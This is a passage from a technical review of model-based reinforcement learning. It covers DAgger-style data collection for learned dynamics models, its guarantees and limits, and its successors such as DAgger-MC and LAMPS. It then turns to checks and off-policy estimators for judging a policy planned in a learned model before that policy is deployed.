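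The learned policy's own coverage ratio, which undermines the guarantee for Batch in Theorem 3.1, has gone. For one round with policy π, the loss against the rival depends on the model's average error over the places π visits and its average error over the places π′ visits, each with weight ½. Batch has data only from ν, so it needs a coverage ratio to convert both. DAgger needs one only for the rival, because the round's batch includes runs of π. A coverage ratio is never below 1, so

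½ (error on d^π + c(π′) × error on ν) ≤ c(π′) × (½ error on d^π + ½ error on ν)

The bracketed term on the right is the model's average error on the batch that its own policy helped to collect. The average of this term over the rounds is the learner's average loss, which equals ε_class plus ε_regret.

The factor γR/(1−γ)² remains, so the amount of data needed is still large. Regret typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. For a problem with S states and A actions, the number of transitions needed in Ross and Bagnell's analysis grows with S²A/(1−γ)⁴, and at γ = 0.99 the factor 1/(1−γ)⁴ alone is 100 million. For simpler model classes, the number needed depends on the complexity of the class, not on the number of states.

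### The jump, continued

In the safe/jump example, Batch chose model 1, which wrongly predicts that a jump lands on the ledge, over model 2, which gives playing safe a small false risk. The robot jumped and earned 0.9 instead of 90. With DAgger, that jump enters the data. The L1 errors of the two models are:

| Data | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Original log | 0.0002 | 0.00198 |
| Batch from a round in which the policy jumps | 0.0101 | 0.00099 |
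| Batch from a round in which it plays safe | 0.0001 | 0.00199 |

After one round, model 2 has about a tenth of model 1's error, so the robot avoids the risk in round two. Collecting new data this way works even if the original log contains no jumps.

When the robot takes the safe option, the new batch contains hardly any jumps and favours model 1 by 0.00189. A batch from a round in which it jumps favours model 2 by 0.00911, 4.8 times as much. If only the data from the rounds count, model 1 has the lower total again after five safe rounds, so the robot jumps in round seven. In the long run it jumps in 17% of the rounds. The mixture of all the policies therefore earns 0.17 × 0.9 + 0.83 × 90, or about 75, while the best single policy earns 90. Anyone who deploys the last policy has a 17% chance of deploying a policy that jumps.

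Switching to whichever model has the lower total error is not a no-regret rule here. The chosen models average an error of 0.0034 on the batches that follow, while keeping either model throughout would have averaged 0.0018 on the same data. A no-regret learner could blend the two models' predictions and adjust the blend in ever smaller steps. The blend settles near 89% model 1, where the planner rates jumping and playing safe equally. The average error falls to 0.0018, and the theorem then bounds the loss at about 18. The robot still jumps in 17% of the rounds, for an average loss of 15, which is close to the bound.

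Real projects fit models by maximum likelihood, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily. Suppose model 1 gives the pit a probability of 1% instead of zero, so that a recorded jump doesn't immediately rule the model out. The robot then jumps in about one round in 31, and the mixture earns 87. If the class also contained the true dynamics, the fit would converge to them and the robot would stop jumping.

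In a round of 200 transitions in which the policy jumps, a physical robot runs that policy about 100 times and falls into the pit every time. The original procedure records about one of those falls. A pessimistic planner never jumps in this example, so DAgger suits projects in which a failure does little harm or someone can interrupt it.

### When the guarantee says little

Theorem 4.1 requires a comparison policy that ν covers, a model in the class that fits the combined data well, and a planner that finds good policies in each model.

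In the collapsing ledge example, every candidate model is deterministic and none of them fits. DAgger climbs onto the ledge in round one, stays there, and records the collapses. The refitted model still predicts that the ledge holds, so the next policy is the same, and every policy earns 50.6 when 90 is possible. The training error, however, rises from 0.000066 on the original log to about 0.005 on the combined data, some 75 times higher, because a quarter of the transitions now come from standing on the ledge.

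Ross and Bagnell say DAgger is guaranteed to find a good policy unless no model in the class has low error on the combined data. In that case the engineer needs a better class, which they would not learn from using Batch.

### The helicopter tests

Ross and Bagnell tested both algorithms on their simulated helicopter. They repeated every experiment 20 times with different random seeds and compared three exploration distributions:

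- points on the desired flight path, with small random noise added to the states and controls;
- the flights of an expert controller, which they computed from the true dynamics;
- the same expert with small noise added to its controls.

In two of the tests, the helicopter had to hover for 20 seconds while random forces and torques pushed it about. One of these had no control delay, and each algorithm collected 100 transitions per round for 50 rounds. The other had the one-step control delay that no model in the class can capture, and ran for 100 rounds. In the third test, the "nose-in funnel", the helicopter had to fly four circles around a vertical axis with its nose pointing at the axis. Each algorithm collected 500 transitions per round for 100 rounds in this test, and used a separate linear model for each moment of the manoeuvre.

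DAgger beat Batch in all three tests with all three exploration distributions. In each hover test, Batch learned to hover well with only one distribution, while DAgger eventually did well with all three. On the funnel, DAgger also worked with every distribution, and Batch did not. DAgger ended up hovering better than the expert. The expert's linear model was accurate near the hovering point, but noise and delay kept pushing the helicopter away from that point, and DAgger fitted its model to the states the helicopter actually visited.

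Ross and Bagnell also tested an earlier method by Abbeel and Ng, which collects data with each new policy but uses the expert only in the first round. On both the hover and the funnel, its performance improved at first and then levelled off, which they attributed to the lack of expert data after that round. This result is their experimental evidence for the even split.

The evidence comes from one simulated helicopter with linear models. The first exploration distribution also needs a simulator, since nobody can place a real helicopter at a chosen state and speed. Ross and Bagnell ended training flights early when the helicopter strayed too far from hovering, on the assumption that someone would then have to recover it. On a real helicopter, a pilot would have to do this each time.

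### Weak planners

Few planners find the best policy in a complex model. Talvitie (2015), in *Agnostic System Identification for Monte Carlo Planning*, showed that DAgger may perform poorly with a suboptimal planner.

The planner scores an action by taking it in the model, continuing with random actions for a fixed number of steps, and averaging the reward over many such rollouts. It then executes the action with the highest average. The scores therefore depend on the model's accuracy in states that random actions reach. DAgger, however, collects data in the states that the executed policy visits, and that policy doesn't act at random. So the model may be accurate along the policy's path but wrong in the states that determine which action the planner chooses.

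Talvitie's variant, DAgger-MC, picks starting points much as DAgger does, but then plays random actions in the real system from each one and adds those transitions to the data. Its guarantee has an extra term for the planner's error, which a better model can't reduce. This error comes from noise in the averages and from random play being a poor guide to an action's value.

In 2017 Talvitie reran the comparison on the Shooter game, using 50 rollouts of 15 steps per decision, 500 training rollouts per round and 50 repetitions. DAgger performed poorly in both versions of the game, even the one with fixed bullseyes, where the model class contained a perfect model. DAgger-MC did well with fixed bullseyes, but with moving bullseyes it also needed self-correcting training. New data thus fixed the mismatch between training states and planning states but not the compounding errors.

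### Fitting the model to what matters

DAgger replans in full after every refit and treats all prediction errors alike. *The Virtues of Laziness in Model-based RL* (Vemula, Song and colleagues, 2023), which Bagnell co-wrote, changed both.

The analysis behind Theorems 3.1 and 4.1 splits the loss against the rival into parts, one of which involves the return that the *model* predicts for the rival. If the rival is some unknown good policy, no one can compute this prediction, and the proof has to assume the worst, a value as large as the effective horizon. Vemula and colleagues found another exact split that uses only the model's predicted values for the learned policy, which a computer can estimate. With π for the learned policy and V̂ for its predicted value, the loss times (1 − γ) is the sum of:

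- how much better the rival's actions are than π's, as judged by V̂, in the states the rival visits;
- γ times the amount by which the model overestimates V̂ at the next state, in the places π visits;
- γ times the amount by which it underestimates V̂ at the next state, in the places the rival visits.

The top line allows planning with less computation. Finding the best policy in a model can take a number of simulated steps that grows exponentially with the horizon. With two actions, a 20-step tree has about a million branches. But the top line requires good actions only in states the rival visits, and ν covers those. The planner can therefore draw states from ν and improve the policy's choices there, which takes a number of steps that grows only polynomially. Vemula and colleagues call this method LAMPS. In LAMPS, the coverage ratio multiplies the planning error too, so the method depends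 more heavily on a good ν.

The other two lines give a **value-aware** loss for fitting the model. It measures the difference between the predicted values of the predicted and real next states, rather than the distance between the states themselves. Vemula and colleagues illustrate this with a decision tree in which only the first choice matters, because one branch leads to a high-cost state and all other states have the same cost. One candidate model is wrong only about the first choice, and the other is right about it and wrong everywhere else. The first model has the lower prediction error, but the value-aware loss favours the second, more useful model because it ignores confusions between states of equal value. In their test on a small tree of this kind, DAgger with the usual loss settled entirely on the first model, while the value-aware version came to choose the second more often.

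The new loss would help the safe/jump robot little. Both models' mistakes there involve confusing a good state with the pit, so they are similarly serious, and the robot would still jump in about one round in seven.

On the helicopter, with ten seeds and 100 new transitions per round, LAMPS found a better policy than DAgger from the same data and made far fewer calls to the planner. On simulated walking bodies, Vemula and colleagues built their methods on MBPO, the short-rollout algorithm of Janner and colleagues. MBPO needed fewer real steps to learn when they added a fixed exploration dataset to its own data. LAMPS did even better on every body, and it matched or beat a version of MBPO with twice the computing budget. LAMPS also clearly outperformed MBPO in a maze with rare rewards. Vemula and colleagues attribute this to LAMPS planning only along recorded states, so that it can't exploit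 the model's errors elsewhere.

There is less evidence for the value-aware loss. It requires computing the learned policy's value in the model, which is easy in a small finite problem or a linear system with quadratic costs. They tested it only in those two settings and say it may be hard to apply to large problems.

### The loop in robot world models

Recent work on large robot world models has returned to collecting data with the learned policy, for a reason close to Ross and Bagnell's. Recordings of robots consist mostly of successful demonstrations, and *VLAW* (2026) reports that models trained on them become over-optimistic. It fine-tunes a pretrained model on the policy's real runs, including the failures. *Rollback* (2026) describes how a search can exploit such optimism, for example by counting an attempt as a success because a block in the model stays upright when it should topple.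 *Rollback* therefore keeps adapting the model as the policy improves. *World-Gymnast* (2026) also allows alternating between running the policy and refitting the model, and the survey *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) lists two more systems that refine a model with the policy's own runs. New data are not always necessary, however. The survey describes DiWA, which adapted robot policies entirely offline inside a frozen model trained on a large collection of undirected play.

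*Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* adapts DAgger most literally. It runs the planner's action sequences in a simulator to get the true states, then retrains the world model on the resulting trajectories. The paper describes the need for a simulator as a major drawback that rules out realistic settings.

### How much new data is enough

*Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2025) measured how much worse an agent performs when it can't collect its own data. The experiments used DreamerV3, a method that trains its policy inside a learned model, on 31 simulated tasks: 18 from a control suite, 8 with a robot arm and 5 small video games. An "active" agent collected a million steps as it learned. A "passive" agent, starting from different random weights, then learned from the active agent's complete data without adding to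 them. A "tandem" agent trained on the same batches as the active agent, in the same order, and differed only in its starting weights.

Both offline agents generally did worse than the active agent, and the tandem agent did worst. In a maze where a ball had to reach a goal, only the active agent succeeded. The median position along each agent's final path had 650 visits in the data for the active agent, 54.5 for the passive agent and 37 for the tandem agent. The active agent's data were good enough to produce a successful policy, but they covered the places where that policy went. A learner with other starting weights tends towards a somewhat different policy, runs into other errors in the model, and cannot check them.

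Chen and colleagues gave the tandem agent an exact copy of the active agent's model at every training step, but on some tasks its policy still did much worse than the active agent's.

Chen and colleagues then let the passive agent add its own runs to the data at regular intervals. When the new runs amounted to 10% of the original data, the passive agent generally matched the active agent's performance. At 1%, its scores fluctuated and on some tasks were lower than with no new data. They suggest that so few runs from a different policy act more like noise than correction.

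A schedule that collected data only when needed used less new data. Every 5,000 steps, the agent ran its policy for four episodes and compared the model's error on those runs with its error on the stored data. If the ratio exceeded 1.35, the agent collected 2,000 new steps. Over the 31 tasks, this added 5.67% on average, or about 57,000 steps. The amount ranged from zero on two tasks to 20.3% on a task in which an arm had to reach a target that it saw through a camera.

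These agents had no penalty for leaving the data, so the gap between the offline and active agents is an estimate for something like plain Batch. Offline methods that use pessimism would probably have a smaller gap.

The contents of the original data also matter. Chen and colleagues trained passive agents on only the later half of the active agent's data, which held mainly successful runs, and these did worse than agents trained on a mixture from the whole period. Expert runs repeat the same few ways of solving a task, so the model learns little about what happens after a mistake. On most tasks, the offline agents benefited from data collected by an agent that sought out states where an ensemble of models disagreed. But such data alone gave much lower scores on two hard tasks, a running quadruped and a robot arm that picks up and places an object, because few of the recorded runs were relevant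 to the task. Rewarding the collecting agent for both the task and the disagreement worked better there, but the best balance differed between tasks.

They advise anyone recording expert demonstrations to record exploratory behaviour as well. This is consistent with Ross and Bagnell's remark that base-policy data can include random actions, and it is easiest to do when planning what to log.

On a physical system, the adaptive schedule would need more real steps than the 5.67% figure suggests, because that figure excludes the checks, which run the policy in the real environment. With 200 checks over the million steps and episodes of 500 steps, as on the maze and one of the running tasks, the checks alone would take 400,000 steps, seven times as many as the schedule adds to the data. Checking less often would reduce this. Chen and colleagues say the next step is to find a test that needs no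 real runs.

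## Judging a policy before it is used

Someone who receives a policy planned in a learned model often has only the logged data, the model and the policy, with no real runs to test it. The policy usually comes with its return in the model and the model's one-step error on held-out transitions, but both figures can look excellent even when the policy fails in the real environment.

### Why the two usual figures prove little

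Planners favour policies whose returns the model overestimates, so a high predicted return is weak evidence that a policy is good. In the safe/jump example, the predicted return was 99.9 and the real return was 0.9. Running the policy in a second model, fitted to separate recordings, gives a fairer estimate, because random errors in the planner's model no longer inflate it. Errors that both models share still inflate it, such as the same wrong prediction about an action missing from all the recordings.

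Low one-step error is the other source of reassurance. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (Singh, 2026) tests whether it is warranted, as part of reproducing LeWorldModel, the image-based model that Du and colleagues used as a baseline. On TwoRoom, the task with a dot and a door, Singh compared three checkpoints (saved versions of a trained network): one from an early run whose faulty input pipeline passed on only one action in five, one released by the original developers, and one from a run with the pipeline corrected.

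All three used the same planner on the same 50 episodes. The goal was a frame from the same recording, 25 or 100 steps after the start. To succeed, the dot had to come within 16 units of its position in that frame, in an arena about 192 units across. One-step error is scaled so that a forecast of no movement would score 1.

| Checkpoint | One-step error | Success, goal 25 steps away | Success, goal 100 steps away | Same, with 150 steps allowed instead of 50 | Average final distance, goal 100 steps away |
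|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.829 | 78% | 54% | 80% | 40.5 |
| Released | 0.410 | 84% | 12% | 14% | 122.5 |
| Corrected | 0.116 | 94% | 20% | 26% | 116.6 |
| Random actions | – | 18% | 0% | 2% | 111.1 |

For near goals, more accurate models led to better planning. For far goals, the least accurate model did best by a wide margin, and the two most accurate ones finished farther from the goal on average than random actions did, although they sometimes reached it and random actions never did. Extra time barely helped them because they overshot. Singh suggests that an accurate model sharpens the differences between plans, so the planner commits to near-maximal actions, but did not test this.

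The result has other possible explanations. The two accurate models took three frames as input and the early one took a single frame, which could explain the difference. Each checkpoint came from one training run. The far goals were also unusual. Recordings stop at 101 frames, so a goal 100 steps away is always the last frame of a recording that hit the limit, usually because the recorded policy had failed to reach its own target. Chance is an unlikely explanation, though, since the released model failed on 23 far goals that the early one reached, and reached only 2 that the early one missed. Choosing by one-step error would have meant picking a model with 20% success over one with 54%.

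The error figure can be wrong. On the same held-out clips, Singh's corrected model had a loss of 4.60 in evaluation mode and 0.015 in training mode. A normalisation layer was dividing by stale stored statistics, and recomputing them reduced the evaluation loss to 0.0086 without changing any weights. Success rates can also be misleading, as the released checkpoint solved 84% of the problems under the settings in the original project's code and 14% under those in its paper.

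### Checking the planned path

The checks below start with the cheapest, and a clear failure in one can make the later ones unnecessary.

The first check is whether the policy stays close to the recorded data. An evaluator runs the policy in the model from recorded starting states and measures the distance from each state-action pair to the nearest recorded pair. The policy fails if any of these distances is many times the usual distance between a recorded pair and its nearest neighbour in another recording. The evaluator looks for the first such step because an average over the path would hide a single bad one. Data support the model's predictions up to that step, but after it the real policy may reach entirely different states from those predicted. The distance has to include the action because, in the safe/jump example, the platform is the most common state in the log and only the jump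 is missing.

Singh skipped this check and went through three training runs before finding out why planning was failing. For quick tests, Singh had built a small copy of TwoRoom that looked almost the same as the original. In the model's compressed space, images from the copy lay 61 units from the nearest training image, while training images lay about 2.4 units from each other. Every planning result from the copy was below random. A test of whether the model's encoding contained the dot's position scored 0.99 throughout, so it did not reveal the problem.

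The next check is to replay recorded actions from held-out states and compare the predicted states with the real ones after 1, 5, 25 and 100 steps, up to the length of the longest plan the planner used. The held-out data should be whole recordings or a later period, because neighbouring transitions are so alike that a random split puts near-copies of the test data into the training data. The model fails this check if, before the end of the plan, its error is as large as that of always predicting the average state.

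Coblin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics Models for Offline Hyperparameter Selection in Real-World RL*, ran this kind of test on a water treatment plant in Alberta. They fitted four models to a week of sensor readings, about 350,000 transitions with 142 channels, and ran each for 30,000 steps. Two of the models, which look up the nearest recorded states and continue as the recording did, produced membrane pressure curves that resembled the real ones. The other two, neural networks trained on one-step error, tended to collapse after 50 to 100 steps. Because step-by-step error can misjudge a forecast with the right shape but the wrong timing, the researchers also used dynamic time warping, which stretches the time axis to align two curves before comparing them. Their test did not involve acting on the plant. A policy will choose actions that the recordings lack, so a model that passes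 may still mispredict the effects of those actions.

The next step is to run the policy separately in each member of the ensemble. It is a warning sign if the members disagree more than they do anywhere in the logged data, or if their predicted returns differ widely. Agreement is weaker evidence that the predictions are right, because the networks can make the same mistake.

*Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Fellows, Wibault and colleagues, 2025) gives a way to check whether the ensemble's disagreement indicates model error. It compares the squared error of the ensemble's average prediction on the logged data with the spread of the members around that average. If the two are about equal, the spread is a fair guide to the error. If the error is several times the spread, the members are making similar wrong predictions. The comparison covers only logged data, so a good result doesn't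 show that the spread is a fair guide for unrecorded actions.

### Checking the predicted value

One check compares the policy's estimated value with the total discounted reward of each recorded trajectory from the same starting state. With rewards of at most 1 and γ = 0.99, no policy can earn more than 100, so an estimate of 130 means that the value network has diverged, which can happen when rollouts are cut off early. An estimate above the best recorded return can be correct. On one halfcheetah log, Fellows and colleagues' policy earned nearly 1.5 times as much as the best policy that had collected the data. But such an estimate needs an explanation, which should identify the recorded stretches that the new policy joins together.

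The log also contains the real return of the behaviour policy. An evaluator can train a copy of that policy on the recorded actions, run it in the model, and compare its predicted return with the recorded one. If the model predicts 95 for the copy and the recorded return is 90, a prediction of 94 for the new policy is not evidence of improvement.

The next step is to evaluate the policy in a pessimistic model, whose prediction is a lower bound on the real return as long as its error estimate holds. If that bound is below the current policy's return, the data do not support a switch. For the jumping policy, the bound is 0.9, compared with a recorded return of 90. Since nobody knows the right penalty weight, it is also useful to calculate the weight at which the new policy's advantage disappears. Suppose the new policy's predicted return is 95, the current policy's return is 90, and the uncertainty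 along the new policy's predicted path adds up to 0.5. The advantage then disappears at a weight of 10. If training used a weight of 8, the case for the new policy depends on that choice of weight.

### Off-policy evaluation

The last check, **off-policy evaluation**, estimates a policy's return without the dynamics model, using data that a different policy (the behaviour policy) collected. The simplest method, importance sampling, reweights whole trajectories. *Low Variance Off-policy Evaluation with State-based Importance Sampling* (2022) describes the weight of a trajectory as the product, over all steps, of the probability that the new policy would take the recorded action divided by the probability that the behaviour policy took it. Trajectories that the new policy would produce more often than the behaviour policy count for more, and the weighted average of the recorded returns is correct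 on average.

The trouble is how far a single estimate can stray from that average. Suppose there are two actions and the behaviour policy picks each half the time, while the new policy picks the better one 60% of the time. Each step multiplies the weight by 1.2 or 0.8. The average weight stays at 1, but the average squared weight grows by 4% per step. Dividing the number of trajectories by the average squared weight gives the number of equally weighted trajectories that would be as informative. With 1,000 recorded trajectories, that number is:

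| Steps per trajectory | New policy picks the better action 60% of the time | 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 676 | 7 |
| 50 | 141 | below 1 |
| 100 | 20 | below 1 |
| 200 | 0.4 | below 1 |

For ANYmal, 200 steps are four seconds of walking. In *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling*, Liu, Bacon and Brunskill (2019) examined two common ways to reduce the variance of importance sampling, one of which weights each reward only by the steps that led up to it. They found that neither always reduces the variance over a finite horizon, and identified conditions under which the variance grows polynomially rather than exponentially with the horizon.

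The other repair weights single transitions. The weight of a state-action pair is the share of time the new policy spends there divided by the pair's share of the data, and the largest weight is the coverage ratio. The return is the effective horizon times the weighted average reward. In the safe/jump log, the effective horizon is 100, and jumps make up 0.0001 of the data, earn 0.9 and have a weight of 100. The pit earns nothing, so the estimate for the jumping policy is 100 × 0.0001 × 100 × 0.9 = 0.9. This is the policy's true return, whereas the planner's model predicted 99.9.

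With 10,000 transitions, however, the whole figure comes from about one recorded jump. A coverage ratio of C can reduce the effective sample size to as little as 1/C of the log's size. If the log contains no jumps, the weight is infinite and the method has no jumps to reweight. In practice, the evaluator also has to estimate the weights from the same log.

A third route, fitted Q-evaluation, learns the policy's value from the recorded transitions by repeated regression and averages it over the starting states. If the learned value differs from its target, the reward plus the discounted value of what follows, by a root-mean-square error of ε on the data, the estimated return can be wrong by up to √C × ε/(1−γ), where C is the coverage ratio. With ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, that is 10 when C = 1, and 100, the whole range of possible returns, when C = 100. All three routes therefore fail when the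 data cover the policy poorly, which is also when the planner is most likely to have gone wrong.

Held-out data also cannot settle which estimate to believe. The obvious score is the squared gap between a value and its target, but van der Laan, Syrgkanis and Kallus (2026) explain in *Model Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation via Bellman Tournaments* why it misleads when the system is random. Suppose a robot steps off a plank and lands with equal chance on a ledge, for a reward of 1, or in a pit, for a reward of 0, and the episode then ends. At γ = 0.99 the plank is worth 0.495. The true values have an average squared gap of 0.123 over the two steps, because no value for the plank can match both outcomes. An estimate that keeps the plank at 0.495 but gives the ledge 0.75 and the pit 0.25 is wrong about both landings, yet its average is 0.062, so it scores better.

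The remedy compares the candidate estimates in pairs. For each candidate, it multiplies the gap at every held-out transition by the difference between that candidate and a rival, then averages the products. Because the gap is not squared, its random part cancels out in the average. In the example, the true values now score 0 and the wrong ones 0.031. The method selects the candidate whose worst score against any rival is smallest, after a penalty that allows for the case where no candidate is exactly right. On a hopper task, its simplest version was often more accurate than an earlier tournament method, and the two were about equal on DeepOPE, a benchmark for such estimators. The analysis assumes that the log covers everything the policy does.

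### Scores that depend on the true environment

Published results pose another problem for an offline user choosing a method. Ni and colleagues say it is common practice to tune a method on its real returns, and they and their competitors did so. A D4RL score therefore shows how well a method can perform after someone has tried many versions on the real task, which an offline user cannot do.

Omi and colleagues trained 162,864 policies with ten offline learning methods and compared the variation caused by the settings with the variation caused by the random seed. The settings caused more variation in 92% of the 731 pairs of method and dataset, but among the best quarter of settings, the two caused about the same amount. An offline user therefore only needs to avoid poor settings, rather than find the best ones. None of the ten methods plans in a learned model, which would add settings of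 its own.

Jackson, Berdica and colleagues (2025) propose a fairer test in *A Clean Slate for Offline RL*. Each method gets one range of settings for all datasets, and the real episodes it uses are counted. They train 20 policies with settings drawn from that range, take 8 at random, and let a selection rule use the episodes one at a time to find the best. The published result corresponds to an unlimited number of episodes. On the six non-locomotion datasets, MOPO, MOReL and COMBO never ranked above sixth out of ten methods, and they did not beat copying the recorded actions with any number of episodes.

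Jackson and colleagues also found that many model-based methods get a less visible kind of help by using the true environment's rule for when an episode ends, so the model never has to learn what counts as a fall. They kept the rule so that their results would be comparable, but call this access unrealistic.

In the experiments, a few trial runs could favor a worse policy, because some policies had a lower average than their rivals but a higher best episode. Suppose a steady policy always earns 80, and five erratic ones each earn 100 half the time and 40 otherwise, for an average of 70. After one trial each, there is a 97% chance that at least one erratic policy looks better than the steady one. Among policies trained on the hopper medium data, the chance of choosing a policy with a lower average but a higher best episode initially rose with the number of trials.

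### Choosing settings from the log alone

Fellows and colleagues tried to remove the true environment from tuning altogether. Their method, SOReL, has three steps.

1. Choose the settings of the dynamics models so that their error on the log is small and about equal to their spread.
2. For each candidate setting of the planner, train a policy across the ensemble and run it in the different models.
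3. Take the median return as the policy's predicted value, and keep the settings with the highest prediction.

The theory behind step 1 bounds the loss in terms of the KL divergence between the models and the truth. At γ = 0.99, with rewards between 0 and 1, a divergence of 0.0001 per step limits the loss to about 20 out of a maximum return of 100. But the bound requires the divergence on the states and actions that policies visit, and the method uses the error on the logged data instead. Ross and Bagnell's coverage ratio measures this same gap.

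On simulated bodies, SOReL predicted returns more accurately than fitted Q-evaluation, with an average error of 120 against 470 on halfcheetah and 70 against 550 on the hopper. The halfcheetah figure leaves out the small datasets for which step 1 had already indicated a problem. Fellows and colleagues collected all these datasets to cover a broad range of behaviour, so they are an easier test than logs like ANYmal's, which come from one good controller.

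A second version, TOReL, tunes existing methods, including MOPO and MOReL. Its predicted returns are inaccurate in absolute terms and serve only to rank the settings. The ranking score had a strong, statistically significant correlation with the real return on 18 of 28 tuning tasks. In a comparison on ten tasks, TOReL achieved such a correlation on six, fitted Q-evaluation on four, and three other estimators on at most one each. On four of five datasets, a tuner using real runs needed between 5,000 and 36,000 steps to match TOReL's choices, and on the fifth it did not match them within the test. An offline user thus falls short of the best achievable score and has little reason to trust the ranking on a third of tasks or more.

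Other projects use cruder signals. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026), a study of when to hold buses at stops, first tuned its policies in a simulated "real environment", then tried choosing them by their average estimated value at the end of training. Early cut-offs and unrecorded actions inflate that average, so it is safest with methods that keep their value estimates low. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026), most work on choosing a learning algorithm offline builds a simulator from the log and runs the candidates in it. Coblin and colleagues did this at the water plant to set the learning rate of a program that predicts sensor readings. The two lookup models generally ranked the learning rates correctly, while the neural networks did poorly. A simulator used this way only has to rank the candidates correctly, but its data has the same gaps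 as that of any policy trained on the same log.

A team can test its selection procedure on simulated data before relying on it. *Model Selection for Off-policy Evaluation* (2025) describes a protocol that treats a known model as the truth, generates a log from it with a chosen behaviour policy, and checks whether a selection method picks the right candidate. The test is most informative when the simulated log has the same size and gaps as the real one.

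### Symptoms, causes and remedies

| Symptom | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| A step of the planned path lies far from any recorded pair | The planner is using a gap in the log | Penalise uncovered actions, or record that action if it is safe |
| Rollout error matches a constant guess before the plan ends | Drift | Shorter rollouts with a cautious value estimate, or layer normalisation |
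| Ensemble members predict very different returns | Little data along the path | A heavier penalty, or new data there |
| Members agree, but their error on the log is several times their spread | A flaw that all the models share | Another model class, or a longer history of readings as input |
| Estimated value exceeds the largest possible return | Bootstrapping from values that training never corrected | Longer rollouts, or the lowest of several value estimates |
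| The model overrates a copy of the behaviour policy | Biased dynamics or reward model | Refit before judging any other policy |
| The return falls sharply in a model fitted to other recordings | Model exploitation | Less search, or planning across many models |
| A slightly heavier penalty removes the advantage | The gain depends on poorly covered steps | Keep the current policy, or test under supervision |
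| Off-policy evaluation rests on a handful of trajectories | Long horizon, or a policy far from the log | Weight transitions instead, or choose a policy closer to the log |
| The policy won a comparison of many settings on one offline score | Selection of lucky errors | Score the winner again on recordings kept aside |
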